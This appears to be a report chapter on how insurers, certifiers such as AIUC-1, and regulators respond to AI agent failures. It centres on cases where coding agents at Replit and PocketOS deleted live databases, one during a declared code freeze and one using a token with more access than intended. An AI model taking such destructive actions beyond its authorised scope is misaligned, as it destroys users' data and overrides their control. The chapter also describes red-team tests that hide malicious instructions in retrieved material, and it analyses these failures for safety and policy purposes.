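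Technology errors and omissions insurance covers a company's liability for mistakes in the technology services it sells. It suits the rental companies' claims because it can pay for purely financial losses. An insurer would struggle to deny that PocketOS's exposed token and outdated backup were mistakes. The ISO form does not affect this policy, but some insurers have sought approval for their own errors and omissions exclusions, including some that bar any claim involving AI.

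PocketOS could also have claimed against Railway and Cursor, whose insurers might then have become involved. In its report, AIUC expects disputes in which a customer blames the developer and the developer blames the customer for giving the agent too much access. Crane and his critics had that argument within days of the deletion.

### Whether an agent counts as an attacker

The break-ins at Hugging Face and other companies raised different questions about cyber policies. Rooprai and Saini reported in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (August 2026) that the insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording. The issues included whether an autonomous agent fits the usual definition of a cyber attacker and who is liable when an agent causes a loss that nobody ordered.

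The Hugging Face intruder came from outside and had no permission to enter. If a policy's definition mentions only persons, an insurer could argue that the policy covers a break-in by a person but not one by an agent, which would be an odd result. Leading cyber insurers have begun to add clauses confirming that a security failure caused by AI is still a security failure. Such a clause would help Hugging Face more than PocketOS, which would first have to show that its security had failed.

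In *When AI goes off-script*, the law firm Browne Jacobson says that cyber policies are broadly adequate for attacks in which people use AI as a tool, but that cover for an agent acting alone is far from clear. It suggests that insurers ask customers who is accountable for each agent, what the agent must not do, and which controls keep it away from other systems. These questions are sensible, but they are a law firm's advice, not evidence of what insurers demand. PocketOS could have answered the last one honestly but wrongly, because it did not know that its token gave access to more than web domains.

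### Policies written for AI

ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents for customer service and sales, is the clearest published example of a link between insurance cover and a safety test. In February 2026 it obtained insurance for the actions of agents that its customers deploy. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the cover depended on certification to the AI agent standard AIUC-1, which involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. The tests included attempts to make the agents give false information or follow malicious instructions.

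AIUC's chief executive made the sales claim that leading insurers were "so confident" in this approach that they offered AI-specific cover to certified companies. The published account omits the insurers' names, any limit on what the policy pays, and whether ElevenLabs had to change anything to pass. The tests also concern voice agents, so they are little evidence of what an insurer would require from a coding agent that can delete databases.

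Armilla and Munich Re cover cases where an AI model performs worse than expected or produces false output. Both have offered performance guarantees, which pay when a model's results fall below an agreed level. The insurer needs test results to agree on that level, which gives it a reason to examine the model. But an average success rate doesn't reflect how severe each failure is. An agent that completes 9,999 of 10,000 tasks correctly would easily meet a 95% target, even if it deleted a customer's only database during the other task.

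Before its planned launch at the end of 2025, Testudo, which arranges cover through the Lloyd's insurance market in London, promised customers no "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to the Big “I”. It offered reports on their exposure to AI lawsuits and cover for claims arising from faulty AI output, including financial loss, injury and property damage. Avoiding audits makes a policy easier to sell, but it also gives up inspection, the main advantage Hartford had in insuring boilers.

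Testudo also declined to insure companies that develop AI, sell it as a service, or customise a model to build their own system. Cursor and Replit would therefore have been ineligible. The companies Testudo would insure could choose an agent and restrict its access, but usually could not redesign it.

Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized American businesses, has the policy that best fits the PocketOS accident. It announced the policy in November 2026 and will sell it from 1 January 2027. An "AI Incident" triggers cover, even if nobody finds an attacker. Such incidents include an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or escaping established controls. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) mentions deleted records among the consequences.

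Under this policy, PocketOS could probably have claimed the cost of investigating and containing the accident. Cowbell also describes cover for restoring operations and for customers' claims, though any payout would depend on the full policy wording. In one of its examples, a bookkeeping firm's agent files tax returns with outdated rates, and the clients sue the firm for their penalties.

Cowbell will consider three factors when it assesses applicants, as Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, explains:

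- observability, or how the business monitors its AI tools
- autonomy, or what the tools have authority to do
- governance, or the controls on their use.

These are the right factors, and Cowbell's software can connect to tools such as Claude and ChatGPT to help assess them. But Cowbell has not announced any minimum requirement, such as a separate backup or human approval for deletions. An insurer could use the same factors to require a safer setup, or just to charge more for a dangerous one. The policy is "non-admitted", which means state regulators do not approve its wording in advance.

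The launch announcements give no limit for this policy. Cowbell's separate cyber policy, Prime One, offers up to $10 million and explicitly covers AI incidents, but Cowbell designed it for companies with annual revenue between $250 million and $1 billion. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, reports insurance specialist Erin Kenneally's warning that specialist AI policies are usually narrow and can have low limits for the risk involved.

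Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). A working version could have stopped the PocketOS deletion before Railway received the command. It would also let the insurer count blocked commands, which are near misses that claims leave out. But Harbor had only just raised $10 million in October 2026, and its plan is not yet evidence that it can recognise dangerous actions.

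### Liability and the demand for cover

A company has little reason to buy liability insurance if nobody can make it pay for the harm it causes. Replit's promised refund to Lemkin cost the company very little, and software companies' standard terms often cap what a customer can recover. If a law made agent companies liable for more of the damage, they would have more reason to buy insurance, and their insurers would have more reason to inspect the product.

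The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for some losses caused by defective products, including software, software used over the internet, and AI systems. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers cannot use their terms of service to escape this liability.

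The directive also counts destroyed or corrupted data as damage in its own right for the first time. However, only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately. It would not cover Lemkin's business contacts or PocketOS's rental bookings. The rental companies could not claim either, since they are businesses.

A private user could have a claim. Crane mentions someone who reportedly lost a dissertation and personal files after asking Cursor to find duplicate articles. If that happened in the EU, the user could seek compensation for the personal files, provided the directive covered the product and the product was defective. According to the directive's preamble, there may be no material loss if the owner can recover the data for free, for example from a backup.

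The effect on business agents will probably be modest. The directive doesn't require manufacturers to buy insurance, and it leaves commercial data loss to contracts and national law. But many products serve both hobbyists and businesses. If Replit's insurer asked for a safer deletion procedure because of private users in Europe, Replit might find it easiest to give everyone the same protection.

The directive could also produce better evidence. When an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. Insurers would have a reason to ask customers to keep the agent's logs, since a missing log could make a claim harder to defend.

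### Withdrawal and control

So far, insurers have done more to limit their own exposure than to change how companies build agents. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers define the limits of AI cover more often through exclusions than through explicit promises to pay. Nobody has counted the policies that contain an exclusion, so it is unclear how much cover insurers have withdrawn. But exclusion filings far outnumber the published cases in which an insurer made a safety measure a condition of cover.

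Withdrawing cover could in theory make businesses more careful, as Abraham and Schwarcz's argument about moral hazard suggests. But this only works if a company knows it is uninsured, and Kenneally believes that many have lost AI cover without realising it. PocketOS had every reason to protect its bookings but did not know what its token could do, and an insurer that had seen similar accidents could have told it.

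Analysts quoted by the Big “I” predict that insurers will start to restore cover for customers whose AI use is disclosed and auditable. An exclusion with that exception would be more useful because it would work as a safety condition.

Insurers can't simply reuse their existing cyber conditions. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found that in 329 (92%), no standard preventive cyber measure would have helped. Multi-factor login can confirm who is using a system, but not whether an authorised agent should delete a database. Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. She also counted only measures that work before a breach. A separate, tested backup would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, but it could have reduced the disruption from a weekend to a short interruption.

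To decide which measures to demand, an insurer needs to know how often accidents happen and how much each measure reduces the cost. Suppose a deletion costs a company $200,000 without a separate backup and $20,000 with one. The backup then saves

$180,000 × (probability of a deletion in a year).

If 1% of companies have a deletion each year, the expected saving is $1,800, and an insurer could afford to spend $500 checking each backup. If only 0.1% do, the saving is $180, which is less than the check costs. Insurers can't use public incident databases to determine which rate is closer to the truth, because the databases don't count the companies that use agents without trouble.

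Claims will help only if insurers record them properly. Chubb tells brokers that AI losses will arrive as claims for cyber breaches, fraud or professional negligence, without an AI label. An insurer would need to record whether an agent was involved, which model and host it used, what access it had, and whether the customer had a backup the agent could not reach. It would also need to know how many of its customers share the same model or host, since every Railway customer was exposed to the same missing delay.

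Some of the missing figures are in hosts' command logs. Insurers could ask for these figures when they insure a host, or pool them with competitors, as fire insurers once shared the cost of testing electrical goods. Meanwhile, an insurer could start by testing whether a customer can restore its database from a copy that the agent cannot delete, which requires no accident statistics.

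## Certificates, audits and technical standards for agents, 2025 to 2026

Most companies that buy or insure an agent cannot test it thoroughly, so they look for evidence that someone else has done so. When the Replit agent deleted Lemkin's database in July 2025, the documents that software buyers usually requested described how a supplier ran its business but not how its agent behaved. By December 2026, a private company was certifying agents, while public bodies had mostly issued drafts and voluntary guidance.

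### What a buyer could ask for in July 2025

Replit had advertised its compliance with SOC 2. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for SOC 2, and an independent accounting firm examines and reports on the company's controls. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add other subjects, such as privacy or availability. A report that covers availability could be useful to a customer because the auditor looks at backups and at whether the company tests its recovery plans.

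A SOC 2 audit covers a company's control over its own systems. An auditor might check that Replit's engineers test changes separately from the live service, but SOC 2 does not require Replit's product to give customers the same separation. In July 2025, the product did not provide it.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard specifically for AI, requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, keep records and correct the problems it finds. The security executive Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the ISO standard covers the management system, not the agent's behaviour. A company could therefore hold the certificate without anyone outside having tried to make its agent delete a database.

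An outside body checks and accredits the firms that certify organizations under ISO/IEC 42001. In the United States, that body is the ANSI National Accreditation Board. It accredited the accounting firm Aprio effective 24 April 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

### The AIUC-1 standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose certificate ElevenLabs needed for its insurance, launched publicly on 23 July 2025, five days after Lemkin found his database gone. One founder, Rune Kvist, had worked at Anthropic, and another, Rajiv Dattani, at the evaluation group METR. Goldman's *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025) reports that the founders had raised $15 million. Their standard, AIUC-1, drew on the EU's AI Act, US government guidance and a catalogue of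 attacks on AI systems, and added requirements for agents.

The law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE helped develop the standard. AIUC also consults a group of corporate security chiefs. The auditor Schellman reported that the group had more than 60 members, and KPMG later reported more than 250. Many members work for companies that buy agents, so they have a reason to want a demanding standard.

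The July 2026 text contains 51 requirements in six areas. AIUC sent it to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, along with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit an agent's access to data according to its task |
| Security | 10 | Keep an agent from acting beyond its authorised privileges |
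| Safety | 12 | Test the system before release |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent did |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the system in cyberattacks |

Some requirements are optional, including a way for users to pause or stop the agent and a system that flags high-risk output for a person to review. Within each requirement, AIUC also separates controls a company "should" have from supplemental ones it "may" have, such as human approval before a sensitive action.

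A company that wants the certificate chooses an auditor accredited by AIUC. Schellman was the first auditor to be accredited. The auditor examines the company's policies, settings and records. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

The tests use more than 5,000 scenarios, including attempts to trick the agent into misusing its tools or revealing data. Mindgard, which sells such tests, cautions in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that this number includes many variations on the same type of attack, such as a malicious instruction typed directly or hidden in material that the agent retrieves. Mindgard also found no published procedure for a company that fails a quarterly test.

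AIUC revises the text every quarter too. In Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), Kvist contrasts this with security standards that change every five to ten years. The difference is visible within 2026. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 requirements in the January version. By July AIUC had added two that are especially relevant to coding agents:

- The company must guard against leaks of passwords, tokens and other secrets, and store those that users give the agent securely.
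- It must steer the agent towards safe patterns in the code it writes, such as established login libraries, and away from software packages that do not exist.

AIUC also reworded a requirement that limited the data an agent collects. It now limits the data an agent can access, which is closer to what went wrong at PocketOS. Because AIUC revises its requirements so quickly, two companies certified in the same year may have met different ones, and a buyer needs to know which version applied.

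ElevenLabs was the first company to obtain the AIUC-1 certificate. Fieldguide (2026), whose agents work for audit firms, obtained it in May. Lovable (2026), which like Replit lets people build software by describing it, announced on 22 July that it was the first certified coding agent platform. *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1* (Gustafsson, 2026) says the review covered 75 agent risks and all 51 requirements. KPMG has a certified AI capability. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, a financial software company, was certified in November.

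Several of these companies work in accounting, where clients already know SOC 2. In October 2026 the AICPA partnered with AIUC. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports their claim that the partnership offers the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The new product combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

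### Replit and PocketOS under the standard

The July 2026 text mentions neither backups nor separate databases for development and live use. The table lists the requirements that come closest to the protections missing at Replit and PocketOS.

| Protection | Closest requirement in AIUC-1 | Would it have made the company add the protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and live databases | Keep the agent within its authorised scope, and block tool calls outside it | Perhaps, depending on the auditor |
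| A token limited to one task | Limit data access by task, and store users' credentials securely | Probably not, for a token left in an unrelated file |
| Human approval before a deletion | Restrict unsafe tool calls | No, because approval is supplemental |
| A backup the agent cannot reach | Document the security of data storage | No |

Whether Replit's agent was certified would have depended on how the auditor understood "authorised scope". A strict auditor could have refused because the agent was able to change live records during development, while a lenient one could have accepted the design because Replit had deliberately given the agent database commands and only one database to use them on. A line in the standard about separate databases would remove the doubt. Lemkin's code freeze would not have settled the matter either, because the requirement to let users stop an agent is optional.

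The new requirement on secrets would probably not have helped at PocketOS. Its examples include scanning what users type or paste, keeping passwords out of generated code, and encrypting stored credentials. None of these covers a token that the agent finds while reading files. Either of two supplemental controls could have stopped the deletion. One is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and credentials the agent can use. The other checks each command against a policy before it runs. A company can apparently earn the certificate without them.

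AIUC-1 certification would have applied to Cursor, which made the agent. But the deletion command and the backups belonged to Railway, the hosting company, and AIUC-1 would cover a hosting company only if it had an agent of its own. A SOC 2 auditor would be better placed to examine Railway's systems, including its off-site copies. This is a good argument for using both AIUC-1 and SOC 2, as long as customers request evidence from the host as well as the agent's maker.

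PocketOS had also set up the token itself, and its suppliers' certificates would not cover that. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificate does not show that a customer has configured the system safely. It recommended that banks test recovery and review each important use of an agent, including its permissions, tools and data connections. The advice on recovery is sound and would be worth adding to AIUC-1.

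The quarterly tests could catch some failures that the written requirements miss. A tester could declare a code freeze, show the agent a database that looks empty, and see whether it runs the command that Replit's agent ran. Mindgard says the test scenarios are based on real events, so AIUC may already do something like this. But neither Lemkin nor Crane was attacking his agent, and a test library made mostly of attacks may include few cases of ordinary use.

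Rare mistakes are also hard to find by testing. Suppose an agent wrongly issues a destructive command in one of every 20,000 tasks. If a tester ran 5,000 ordinary tasks, the chance of seeing no such command would be

(1 − 1/20,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.78.

The agent would probably pass, and then issue about 50 destructive commands in its next million tasks. A separate database or a delayed deletion limits the damage however often the agent issues such commands, so it matters whether a standard requires one.

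AIUC-1 would help more after an accident. Its basic controls include a record of every tool call, so an investigator could see the deletion command without relying on the agent's apology. AIUC would treat a model's own account of its reasoning as unverified. It also wants financial companies to classify near misses the same way and note which control prevented the loss. But the July text doesn't require certified companies to share near misses with one another, so Lovable could pass every test without learning what had nearly happened at a competitor.

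### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were too generous. Boeing's employees had a similar conflict when they checked the 737 MAX for the FAA.

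Zeltser is also concerned that auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already hurt SOC 2's reputation. Another concern is that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the company seeking the certificate decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. A company could certify a cautious agent and sell a more powerful one beside it. Zeltser advises buyers to ask exactly what the auditor examined and to request the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

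AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. Hartford's boiler inspectors worked on the same principle. Stan (2026) similarly argues in *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* that an insurer's willingness to bear losses is a more concrete form of accountability than a voluntary code.

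The reply is weaker if another company pays the claims. According to Mindgard, AIUC designs and prices the policies, but a licensed partner insurer issues them and is liable for the losses. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on the number of claims. Mindgard attributes some of this to media reports and competes with AIUC for customers' attention, so the details are worth confirming with AIUC.

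An invented example shows why the arrangement matters. Suppose a certified company pays $50,000 for its certificate and $100,000 for its insurance, of which AIUC keeps 20%. AIUC earns $70,000 a year from this customer. There is a 3% chance each year of a $2 million claim, and a stricter test would halve it. The stricter test saves whoever pays the claims an average of

0.015 × $2 million = $30,000 a year.

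If AIUC's commission falls by 5% of each claim, the test saves AIUC only $1,500. Turning the customer away would cost it $70,000. A company that bore the whole loss would save twenty times as much from the test, so it would have more reason to make the test stricter.

AIUC has other reasons to be careful. If certified agents caused large losses, its partner insurers could withdraw and leave it with nothing to sell. Large customers might also stop asking for the certificate. But these pressures may take years to build, as they did with credit ratings.

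Underwriters' Laboratories, by contrast, tested products but did not sell policies. AIUC could move closer to that separation by letting the partner insurer choose the tester. The AICPA partnership could also help, but only if it gives somebody outside AIUC a say in the tests or the decision to certify. AIUC acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and warns that relying on a few assurance providers could give many companies false confidence at once.

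The certificate still has some value despite the conflict, because it shows that somebody outside Lovable has tried to make its agent misbehave. A SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not show that. Better evidence would be the share of applicants AIUC rejects, and how often the agents it certifies cause losses compared with similar uncertified agents.

### Public standards for agents

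Public bodies do not have AIUC's financial interest, but they work more slowly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards institute, began its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars:

- help industry develop standards for agents, and promote American leadership in international standards bodies
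- support openly developed protocols, the shared rules that let agents and other software work together
- fund and carry out research on the security and identity of agents.

NIST began by requesting information on agent security, due by 9 March, and comments on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation, due by 2 April. It also planned meetings with particular industries from April. The concept paper is the part of this work most relevant to the PocketOS accident, but it is several steps away from being a standard, and nobody has to follow it.

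NIST had already proposed, in August 2025, adapting its catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents. It also released a draft guide to cybersecurity and AI that year. Its older AI Risk Management Framework is finished, but it is voluntary and does not lead to a certificate. In mid-2026 Mindgard still described AIUC-1 as the only published standard written for agents that included independent certification, and thought a rival was most likely to come from NIST.

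Singapore issued guidance sooner. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework specifically for agents, which recommends limiting the tools and data an agent can reach and having a person approve actions that are hard to reverse. The approval recommendation would have applied to both deletions, whereas AIUC treats human approval as a supplemental control.

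The European standards body ETSI published security requirements for AI systems in April 2025, three months before the Replit deletion. One requirement is to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. The requirements are not specific to agents, and companies choose whether to follow them.

In July 2026, AIUC commented on the Financial Stability Board's draft guidance for banks, insurers and other financial companies. AIUC says the draft covers limits on an agent's access and transactions, human approval, emergency stops and tests in which people attack the agent. A final version would not bind banks directly, but national supervisors could use it when examining them. Those supervisors could not reach PocketOS unless a bank became its customer.

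The EU has binding rules, but they don't yet provide the missing controls. European standards bodies are writing technical standards for the AI Act's requirements on high-risk systems, and delays in that work were one reason the requirements were postponed. A company that follows a finished standard will be legally presumed to comply. However, the high-risk requirements do not cover a general coding agent. The Cyber Resilience Act fits a product like Cursor better, and adds security requirements for product design from 11 December 2027. These mainly cover protection against attacks and unauthorised access, so it is uncertain how much they would help when an agent deletes data with a working token.

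A buyer can still make voluntary guidance binding through a contract. A large company choosing a coding agent in December 2026 could require separate databases, restricted credentials and a backup the agent cannot access, whatever certificate the supplier held.

### Audits of frontier developers

The other new audits cover the companies that train the most capable models. Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first American state law to do so.

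The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary but has an earlier deadline. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before they have those standards, a problem similar to the one steamboat inspectors had after 1838.

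These audits examine developers, not agent products. They may show whether Anthropic follows its own safety procedures, but not whether Cursor restricts its agent or whether Railway delays a deletion. AIUC points out that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether somebody has set up a particular agent safely. Most companies that build agents on other developers' models will not have to be audited.

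An audit of a developer could still benefit customers indirectly. If auditors found that a model often ignored instructions to stop, the developer might correct the fault in every product that used the model. That would require auditors to look at everyday failures as well as catastrophic ones, and Illinois wrote its law with catastrophes in mind.

Developers who choose their own auditors create the same conflict of interest as companies that pay for their own credit ratings. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises this objection to proposals for the government to license private organisations that compete to certify developers. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. This would give the assessor a stronger incentive to be accurate than AIUC seems to have. But many insurers are trying to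 exclude AI from their coverage, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any of them could pay.

The government could also choose and pay the auditors itself. Congress did roughly this for steamboats in 1852.
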